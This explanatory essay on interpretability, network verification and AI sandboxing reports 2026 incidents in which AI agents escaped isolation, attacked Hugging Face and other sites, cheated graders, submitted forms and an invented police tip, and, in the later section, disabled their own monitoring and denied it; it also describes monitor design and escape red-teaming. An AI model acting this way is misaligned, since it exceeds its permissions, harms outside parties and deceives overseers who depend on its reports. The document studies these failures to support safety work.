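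Wentworth gives the example of a small diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet and slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand only because of its labels. Replacing them with random strings would leave the mathematics unchanged, but a reader would have no idea what it was about. Wentworth concludes that neural networks are no less interpretable than such diagrams. Byrnes thinks this goes too far, because a model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than one with 5,000. But if one method needs a trillion unlabelled parameters and another needs a quadrillion, people can't read either. He considers an image classifier with 5 million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names only slightly easier to read than one with 100 million weights.

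A researcher in probabilistic programming, which writes statistical models as computer code, replied that people already understand some very large models of the world, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and a simulator of epidemics. But people wrote those programs by hand, and the researcher accepted that methods for generating such programs automatically are at an early stage. Another reply was that understanding a network's structure helps even when its contents are unreadable. If researchers found that a network was applying a known method of inference to a huge unlabelled diagram, they would know a lot about how it reached its conclusions, and there would be fewer places where a dangerous computation could go unnoticed.

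Byrnes agrees that more structure is better but expects it to be far from enough for an AGI. The concept models support his view so far, since Steerling-8B's backbone still has billions of unlabelled parameters.

Wentworth also doubts that designers can choose the right units in advance. He compares this to drawing a map of New York, and then adjusting it, without ever looking at the city. Leo Gao disagrees and argues that even crude guesses have brought researchers closer to the concepts that models use. Such guesses include requiring few active features and few connections between them. Gao seems right about small models, since a wrong guess would not have made their circuits simpler.

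### Units, networks and systems

People can know what a unit computes, what a trained network computes, or what a system does in a particular environment. In a coding assistant, they might know that a certain neuron is positive on double quotation marks. Knowing what the network computes would include knowing how likely it is to produce each possible next token after any given text. The system also includes tools and memory. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next command. To predict the system's behaviour, someone would also need to know what is on the computer and who else might change it.

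Even with complete knowledge of a network, a system's behaviour can be hard to foresee. Suppose a network has two neurons, and r is the usual rule of keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero:

y = 2·r(x) − 4·r(x − ½)

For inputs between 0 and ½, the second neuron is off and the output is 2x. For inputs between ½ and 1, it is on and the output is 2 − 2x. There is nothing else to know about the network. Now give it a memory of one number, so that each output becomes the next input:

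| Passes | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Starting at 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.804 | 0.784 | 0.864 | 0.544 | 0.176 |

The system that starts at 0.200 alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever. The other stays close for a few passes and then behaves completely differently, because the gap between them doubles on every pass until it is large. After 30 passes, an error of one ten-billionth in the starting value grows to about 0.1. An AI agent takes its inputs from the world, which nobody can measure that precisely. This network is an extreme case, and a real system might correct small differences instead of magnifying them, but nobody could tell which by examining the neurons one at a time.

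However, it is easy to prove that this system will never output a number below 0 or above 1, because any input from 0 to 1 gives an output from 0 to 1. People can therefore guarantee a limit on a system's behaviour without being able to predict that behaviour. Conjecture asked only for limits, and Filan's filter similarly has to rule out catastrophe but does not have to forecast every action.

### What no general method can do

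Limits are harder to prove for larger networks. A stack of 30 copies of the two-neuron network has only 60 neurons, but the graph of its output is a zigzag with 2³⁰ (about a billion) straight pieces. A rule might hold on all but one of them.

Networks whose neurons follow the rule r are called ReLU networks. A verifier checks a property of such a network by determining whether any input in a given range produces an output that violates it. When the on-off state of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and standard methods can check it quickly. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so a network with 300 neurons could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

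Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. Confirming that a given input breaks the rule is quick, but no known method can quickly find such an input, or show that there is none, for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The result concerns exact answers in the worst case, and many individual networks are much easier to check. The team's verifier, described in *Reluplex* (2017), takes advantage of this by considering a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to. For example, if a neuron computes r(x − y) and the verifier has established that x is at least 2 and y is at most 1, the neuron must be on, so the verifier can skip the other case. In a follow-up, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), they report using it to verify properties of 45 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance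 system, each with 300 ReLU neurons.

Finding circuits can be just as hard. Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2025 that many versions of the problem are intractable, so researchers should not expect a fast search that always finds a particular kind of circuit, such as the smallest one for a task. Researchers instead use approximate searches such as pruning, which can give misleading results.

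*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that no procedure can decide for every program whether running it will harm people. The proof assumes that such a procedure exists and applies it to a new program, which runs a given harmless program T on a given input and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program causes harm only if T finishes, so the procedure would also determine whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

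*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containing AI, notes that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs. The proof does not rule out proving a particular program harmless. A checking procedure could also return "harmless" for some programs and "don't know" for the rest.

### Building only what people can check

These results apply to arbitrary programs, but developers could build only systems they can check and reject everything else, including some harmless systems. For example, a program whose loops all have fixed limits always finishes. A single pass through a transformer also takes a fixed number of steps, so Turing's result doesn't rule out checking what it does. However, the number of possible inputs makes checking difficult. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 tokens.

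Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried to build networks that can be checked by a solver, a program that either finds a counterexample to a claim or proves that there is none. In small models, Somani verified circuits for closing quotations and matching types of bracket, and showed that every connection in them was necessary. A model on the scale of GPT-2 required more changes. Somani changed the activation function and the way attention is weighted, removed a standard rescaling step, and replaced some attention heads with short programs. Removing the rescaling step increased the loss by only 0.0087. But for the bracket task, the extracted circuit matched the model exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads, so extracting it had simplified nothing. A circuit that Somani constructed for quotations passed with three connections. Somani concludes that at this scale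 "we must build the object we can verify".

Researchers can also use verifiers to search for circuits. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find circuits that provably agree with the model on every input in a region. This would rule out some of the misleading circuits that ordinary pruning produces, at least within that region. But *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) says that such methods currently work only on small models. Attention is one reason, since verifiers that give complete answers scale poorly to attention layers, according to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

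By September 2026, verification had reached single layers of language models with up to about two billion parameters. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders, which stand in for part of a model and express its activations as readable features. They defined a region containing the activations that variations of a sentence produced at one layer, and used a verifier to prove an upper limit on how much the replacement could differ from the original anywhere in that region. For GPT-2, the difference grew in later layers. Retraining one replacement with the verifier in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%.

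Ladner and Althoff also describe how proofs about single layers could be combined into a proof about a whole model. Each block's proof would hold for a region of inputs, and the block before it would have to provably keep its outputs inside that region. This is a strict version of the well-understood connections that could answer Wentworth. They can't do this yet. For the layer of GPT-2 they studied most closely, the region is about five times too small.

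Byrnes doubts that proofs will ever cover what matters most, an AGI's effects on the world. Such a proof would need a formal description of the real world, which nobody has. Developers could still prove narrower facts about the network, such as that it never produces a certain kind of command. They would then need a separate argument, which might be wrong, that avoiding those commands is enough to prevent harm.

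### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

If understanding a network's parts helps to predict the whole, it should make facts about the whole easier to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 models to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and no neuron layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

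The models all work in much the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. In the sequence 10, 20, 17, 3, it gives 20 about 40 times as much weight as 17, so 20 almost entirely determines the output.

There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences, so the team could prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. They then used their understanding of the models to write shorter proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy. In total they tried 102 strategies, including these four:

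| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Use the model's division into three paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use how the head attends and copies | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for inconsistent worst cases | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof treats the model as three paths. One determines which numbers the head attends to, another determines what it copies, and the third bypasses the head. Gross and colleagues showed that if a model is right on certain simpler sequences, it must be right on the full one. For 10, 20, 17, 3, the simpler sequences contain only the largest number, the last number and one of the others, so some use 20, 3 and 10, while others use 20, 3 and 17. This leaves far fewer cases to check, so the proof takes about 4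 million times fewer operations than trying every sequence. Its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

This is probably the clearest evidence that knowing the parts can help predict the whole. The guarantee covers every possible input, including those a test might miss. The proof assumes the worst about anything the researchers' explanation leaves out, so if the explanation is wrong, the proof remains valid but guarantees less.

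But the shorter proofs also show how hard it is to combine what is known about the parts. Suppose a proof calculates the worst cases for the attention path and the copying path separately, then adds them. The first might occur when one of the numbers is 5 and the second when the same number is 60, so the proof allows for a combined failure that could never happen. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by separating out each path's average effect, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

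Small unexplained errors are harder to deal with. Suppose that each of 1,000 components adds an error of either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 3. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they replaced each of several matrices with a simple approximation. The errors were small in practice, but the worst case was so much larger that the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why errors cancel, and suggest settling for weaker arguments about what typically happens instead of proofs.

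Later work extended the method to small models that do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations again led to better guarantees, and that the main obstacle to using larger models is writing the proofs by hand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee, so the method can grade an explanation from any source. It could therefore test explanations written by a machine.

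### Explanation by language models

Language models now do much of the labelling that used to take researchers years. Ladner and Althoff describe this technique as the dominant way to label the features of a replacement network, and Leong's proposal builds on it. A language model also scores how well each label fits. The effort of labelling each part is therefore no longer a strong objection to interpretability at scale.

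The scores overstate how informative the labels are. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found that features from networks with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Other researchers found that two replacement networks trained on the same model and data learn different features.

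Ladner and Althoff also tested whether the features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after, dividing the number in both lists by the number in either. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the sparse autoencoder's features scored 0.27 when a single word was replaced with a synonym and 0.05 when a language model rephrased the sentence. A score of 0.05 means that only about 2 of the 20 features stayed the same. In one example, swapping one word for a synonym replaced features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture, so someone who relied on them would have approved a request they should have refused.

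The replacement networks were not the only cause of this. Changing one word also altered GPT-2's own prediction of the next token in 21% of cases, so some of the features may have changed because the model's computation did. Larger models might be less sensitive to wording. Scores for the other four models were mostly higher, but still well below 1.

Some newer tools feed a model's activations directly to a language model and let people ask it questions about them. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such a tool might report that a model was thinking about being evaluated when nothing in the activations represents this. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the answer, so the mistake would be hard to catch. Filan's rule against unchecked machine-learning tools would exclude both these tools and automated labelling.

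Using language models to label the components also doesn't answer Wentworth's objection. If ten thousand researchers who each explain one circuit would not produce an explanation of the whole, ten thousand copies of a language model would not either. Language models might also be able to work out how the parts combine, but people would then need a way to check an explanation too long for them to read.

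Formal proofs could make that possible, because a small, well-understood program can check each step, so nobody has to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Ladner and Althoff already do this to some extent: they used AI tools to write their mathematical proofs in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and had a machine check them. If language models could write compact proofs for larger networks, the work that Gross and colleagues did by hand would take much less effort. People would still have to decide what to prove and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

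## How developers train and test models offline

Nobody can yet prove how a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) will behave, so developers limit what it can reach while they train and test it. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed live internet access in some of this work until a series of incidents in 2026.

### Why agents had live access

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A typical one, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025), has a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access for running commands, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. A model needs practice to use such tools well, and according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI considered live access useful for teaching a model to browse.

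Agents practise through reinforcement learning, which rewards the final result. According to The Decoder, this is far more efficient than collecting human demonstrations of every click and keystroke, and it lets OpenAI train agents on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones) at once. But if only the final result counts, training can reward a forbidden shortcut as much as a legitimate solution, and on a live network the shortcut may involve someone else's computer.

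Coding tasks also require access to the existing software packages that programs depend on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that when the company turned off internet access for a task, it still let models install certain packages through a service on its own network. An agent without internet access could therefore still communicate with another machine.

Developers also had reasons to allow live web access during evaluations. The obvious way to test whether a model can find something on the web is to let it search the web. Cybersecurity evaluations usually take place in a simulated network, but developers switch off some of the released version's safeguards to find out the most the model can do. This makes the tested model more dangerous than the released one, so any failure of isolation matters more.

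### The parts of an offline set-up

OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's commands, such as editing a presentation. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the company uses both restricted containers and lightweight virtual machines. A virtual machine is usually a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system core, while a container shares one with other programs on the same computer.

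OpenAI tightened its requirements for sandboxes in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends them to ordinary software that handles a model's output, as well as to code the model writes. A program that opens a model's files to grade them may also need a sandbox, because a malicious file could take control of the program.

OpenAI draws a boundary around the sandbox and includes only the resources an agent has permission to use. An agent fixing a bug might get a copy of the code, some tests and a store of approved packages. OpenAI, as quoted by IANS, says the boundary has to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". A written instruction to stay off the internet would not meet this standard, because it works only if the agent follows it.

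The boundary has several layers, including identity checks, traffic filters and separate network segments. OpenAI aims to ensure that no single failure would let an agent reach the internet or another internal network. If two barriers each failed independently once in 100 attempts, both would fail together once in 10,000. The real benefit is smaller, because an agent can keep trying and one staff mistake can weaken both barriers.

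Agents inside the boundary still have browsers and other computer tools, but they use them on web pages that OpenAI has stored offline. This practice matters commercially because many of OpenAI's recent models are meant to power agents such as Dots, which browse and operate apps for customers. UNN noted that it is not yet clear how well models learn from the stored pages compared with the live web.

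OpenAI also restricts contact between agents. It intends most to work alone, but for some tasks it lets an agent delegate work to others and exchange messages with them. TuttoTech's *OpenAI ha deciso di addestrare i modelli di frontiera senza Internet* (2026) reports that agents may now communicate only through specific channels. Without this limit, agents on separate tests could pool what they find and do much more than any could alone.

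The last part is monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any reasoning it has written out, and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who then have 30 minutes to either confirm a false alarm or pause the work. Even if everyone meets these targets, a serious violation could continue for about an hour after the first sign of it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

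The activation detectors use the model's internals but don't require anyone to understand its components. A detector can learn that certain activations tend to accompany data theft even if no one knows what those activations represent.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. For many of the tasks, it had not enabled internet access or contact between agents, but the agents obtained both. An OpenAI team noticed signs of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a related service outage in early July did not realise how serious it was. They made repairs, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed. By July 8, agents were using the internet and exchanging messages again.

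The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. It is very difficult, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on outside services, including Hugging Face.

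Over the following days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack affected four other services but did not name them. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, although the company says customer data was not affected.

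Most of the agents had already cheated to get the right answer by then, so the attack did not improve their scores. They carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were probably doing something unauthorised, but continued. Others read the messages and refused to take part.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and it discovered their role the next day, nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw signs of trouble.

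OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and a different kind of incident would be a harder test.

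The company also repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. In the best case, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A stripped-down test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves as a product, although it still shows what the model can do.

OpenAI also traced part of the problem to training. During one run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. The company is now teaching models to stop or ask for clarification when a task seems impossible.

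### OpenAI's August rules

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. Smaller runs and evaluations continued, partly to check whether the new safeguards worked.

The company applied its strictest security to all cybersecurity work and to Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. Staff moved safety research first.

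OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers any use of tools, including employees' everyday work. Previously, the company monitored the work it considered riskiest, which did not include the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack.

These rules strengthened isolation without imposing a general ban on live access, which OpenAI announced only in October.

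### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It went through more than 141,000 runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April.

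These models could reach the internet without escaping, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs, and another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search, which brought the total to four incidents, all in evaluations built by Irregular.

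Irregular had also run tests for OpenAI, with a similar result. OpenAI says the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address. Its model broke into the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

A monitor that searches the model's reasoning for a plan to escape might miss an incident like this, because the model treated its actions as part of the task the testers had set. Somebody has to check the network connection itself rather than rely on the test's description of the environment as offline.

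In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the internet connection was intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5, again running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during this test.

Anthropic paused some of its training and moved staff to security work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous role, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. Their agreement initially ran for eight weeks.

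### The escape of September 20

OpenAI's offline world was already in use by September. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a company statement which says that a model found a way out of it on September 20. (IANS dated this to September 2, apparently in error.)

The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from some clues. Its search tool did not help, so it found a way to question a public chatbot outside its isolated environment. Nobody had asked the agent to test the barriers. The incident was much smaller than the one in July, but it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening the isolation.

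ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and that a member of staff acknowledged it about three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff were unsure whether they needed to end the experiment, and stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert. If OpenAI's August rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

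Detection time had therefore fallen from weeks to minutes, but the response still took two and a half hours. Software can send many requests a minute, so a more harmful agent could have done serious damage before anyone stopped it.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It added two blocks and says either one alone would have prevented the escape. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1.

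### What the October rules cover

Anthropic published its own restriction on October 9, after extending its review beyond cybersecurity. In most of the new cases, a model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. For example, when a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on the university's server to finish the calculation. Other models obtained public records that normally cost money.

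Several cases involved forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model had a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the copy had either failed to load or been closed by accident. A practice copy gives limited protection if the model can still reach the original.

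Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the invented police tip, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. The police department found no sign that anyone had gained access to its systems, but called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

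Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. It also built tools to detect and block this kind of behaviour, and reported that they blocked every case it had already found. That result doesn't show how well the tools would handle new cases.

OpenAI's announcement followed on October 23. It applies to frontier training and most evaluation, and describes a policy that the company had already put into effect. The two rules cover different stages of a model's life:

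| Stage | Anthropic, October 9 | OpenAI, October 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Not covered, though Anthropic is removing or fixing training tasks that reward working around restrictions | No live internet for frontier models |
| Evaluation | No live internet for internal evaluations | No live internet for most evaluations of frontier models |
| Internal use by staff | Not covered, though Anthropic plans to move agents to isolated, centrally managed infrastructure | Not covered, though OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools |
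| Use by customers | Not covered | Not covered |

The gap in Anthropic's rule matters because the company partly blames training for the behaviour it found. Some training environments may have taught models that finding a loophole would earn a reward. A model could still learn this in a training environment that the rule does not cover, then behave the same way in an offline evaluation, where it would do less harm. Fixing the environments that reward loopholes addresses the cause more directly, if Anthropic can find them all.

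A ban limited to evaluations also leaves a gap for staff use. It would not have prevented one of Anthropic's October cases, in which Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency without paying while a company researcher was using it for ordinary work. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic will also use safety classifiers to check on its internal agents more often, but this would supervise the agents without taking them offline.

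Anthropic's rule is also somewhat unclear about tests run by outside partners, which caused the company's most serious incidents. An evaluation that Anthropic commissions from another company may or may not count as "internal". OpenAI's exception for some evaluations is similarly unclear, since it may or may not cover the riskiest ones.

Anthropic briefed the White House on the October cases, some of which affected federal, state and local government websites. According to IANS, the incidents prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. Such a directive does not necessarily require companies to keep models offline, since they could secure their systems in other ways.

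### OpenAI's attempts to break its own barriers

During the September pause, OpenAI assigned teams of agents to look for weaknesses in isolated copies of its research infrastructure. The agents ran on the company's models with the strongest hacking abilities and had access to source code and details of the systems' setup. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal security boundaries and exchanging messages with agents they were not supposed to contact.

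They found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape virtual machines, and ways for separated agents to communicate. OpenAI says it has fixed or strengthened the affected systems, reported flaws in outside software to its maintainers, and added monitoring for unapproved cooperation between agents.

The agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit" while hiding from the monitors. They may still have found routes that were difficult to use or that the monitors would have noticed. Detectable routes matter because the agent that escaped on September 20 stayed connected for hours even though the monitors noticed it.

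The tests tested the barriers more severely than ordinary training would, because OpenAI had told the agents to break out and given them inside information. In most of the communication tests, researchers also pointed the agents towards possible channels or supplied a method, which an agent working on an ordinary task would have to find for itself. But the tests covered only what current models could find in the time available, and OpenAI has reserved computing power to keep repeating them.

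IlSoftware.it's *OpenAI ha deciso* points out that the results also come from the company whose barriers were being tested. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

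## What isolation does not prevent, and what it costs

Even a flawless barrier leaves an AI system one way out of isolation, because people have to read its output to get any use from it. Chalmers made this argument in 2010. He suggested that developers first create very intelligent machines inside simulated worlds and study their behaviour there, which is close to the proposal to keep an AI offline until people know its behaviour. But anyone who watches a simulated world learns something from it and may act differently as a result. Chalmers still considered a simulated world safer than giving the machine a physical body.

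Two years later, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, researchers at the University of Oxford, examined an AI that only answers questions, which they called an oracle. They considered precautions such as limiting it to text and resetting it after each exchange to make it harder for the oracle to pursue a plan over many conversations. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

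Developers can reduce the risk by restricting a system's output, but this also makes it less useful. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so a 300-word answer, at about 1,800 characters, carries about as much information as 1,800 yes-or-no answers. Even one bit can do harm if somebody relies on it, as when an engineer asks whether a dam is safe and gets a wrong "yes".

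Cutting the network connection leaves three routes to harm. The system can influence the people who read its output, people can use its code or designs elsewhere, and the barrier can have faults.

### Influence on the people who read the output

For a long time, the evidence that an AI might talk its way out consisted of thought experiments and a few games. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an isolated AI in two text conversations with people who had said nothing would persuade them to release it. Both released it, but he never published the conversations, so nobody else can judge what persuaded them.

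Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide much better evidence about persuasion in general, from four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift in agreement, compared with people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated.

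| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
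| Six AI models | A prompt telling them to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about that length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's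 claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The effect of the AI's policy conversations also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among the people who took part in a follow-up survey.

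Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI could influence the people who audit it, but they did not test this. Their participants were paid survey takers with no rule to uphold and little to lose by changing their minds. An operator at an AI company knows that the text comes from a machine, may have orders to keep it offline, and may need a colleague's agreement to connect it. Knowledge of the subject might help slightly, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. But an operator may also use the same system every day for months and come to trust it, whereas the study tested short conversations between strangers. The effects fade, but that is not very reassuring because an operator has to make the wrong decision only once.

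One easy precaution the study suggests is to limit how much, and how quickly, a system can write to anyone who decides whether to release it. Going by the results, a system limited this way would be about as persuasive as a coached debater, so requiring two people to approve a connection would still be sensible.

Some of the readers are now AI systems, such as the investigators that examine OpenAI's agents, and a model's written reasoning can mislead them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. The persuasion study does not show whether a model could also persuade an AI investigator not to raise an alert.

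### Code and designs that people use elsewhere

An isolated model can write a program that an employee copies to a connected computer. Isolating the model does not limit what the program does there. A reviewer can read the program before the employee copies it, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether running it will cause harm, and AI systems can write code much faster than people can review it. Designs for a chip or a medicine raise the same problem, but chips and medicines take longer to make and test, which gives people more chances to notice a fault.

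This happened on a small scale at OpenAI in early October 2026, after the company had moved its frontier training offline. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that two agents doing internal programming work weakened the company's monitoring. One switched off alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. According to OpenAI, both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them.

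Neither agent needed internet access to do this, because changing code was its job. The risk grows as developers use AI for more of their own programming, since the code may include the software that isolates or monitors the next model. Blocking the agents from editing the monitoring software would have prevented both incidents. A ban on internet access doesn't limit what agents can edit inside the company.

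### Faults in the barrier

Barriers also fail because of ordinary mistakes, as several did in 2026, and staff at a large laboratory have many chances to make them. If they made 1,000 changes a week to the environments where models train, and each change had a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a gap, they would open one about every ten weeks. The chance of a year without one would be below 1%. These figures are invented, but OpenAI does have thousands of researchers changing these environments. Most gaps might be harmless, but an agent that is stuck on a task has a reason to look for them.

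Even an air gap, which people usually treat as the strongest kind of barrier, can fail. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, although the plant's control computers had no internet connection. Stuxnet differs from an AI escaping isolation because people wrote it and it had to get in rather than out.

In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens said that he and others there had long urged security researchers to strengthen sandboxes. In 2025, when some people still dismissed sandbox escapes as science fiction, his group published work on software and hardware that would make them harder. He also said that companies have good reason not to publish detailed descriptions of their sandboxes, but that faults are more likely to be found when more people examine a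 system. Outsiders also cannot fully verify the companies' accounts of what went wrong.

### What isolation costs a developer

Researchers now start experiments, read results and fix problems from their offices. A true air gap would cut their connection as well as the model's, and Adler told Fortune in October 2026 that research teams would practically have to live in the data centres.

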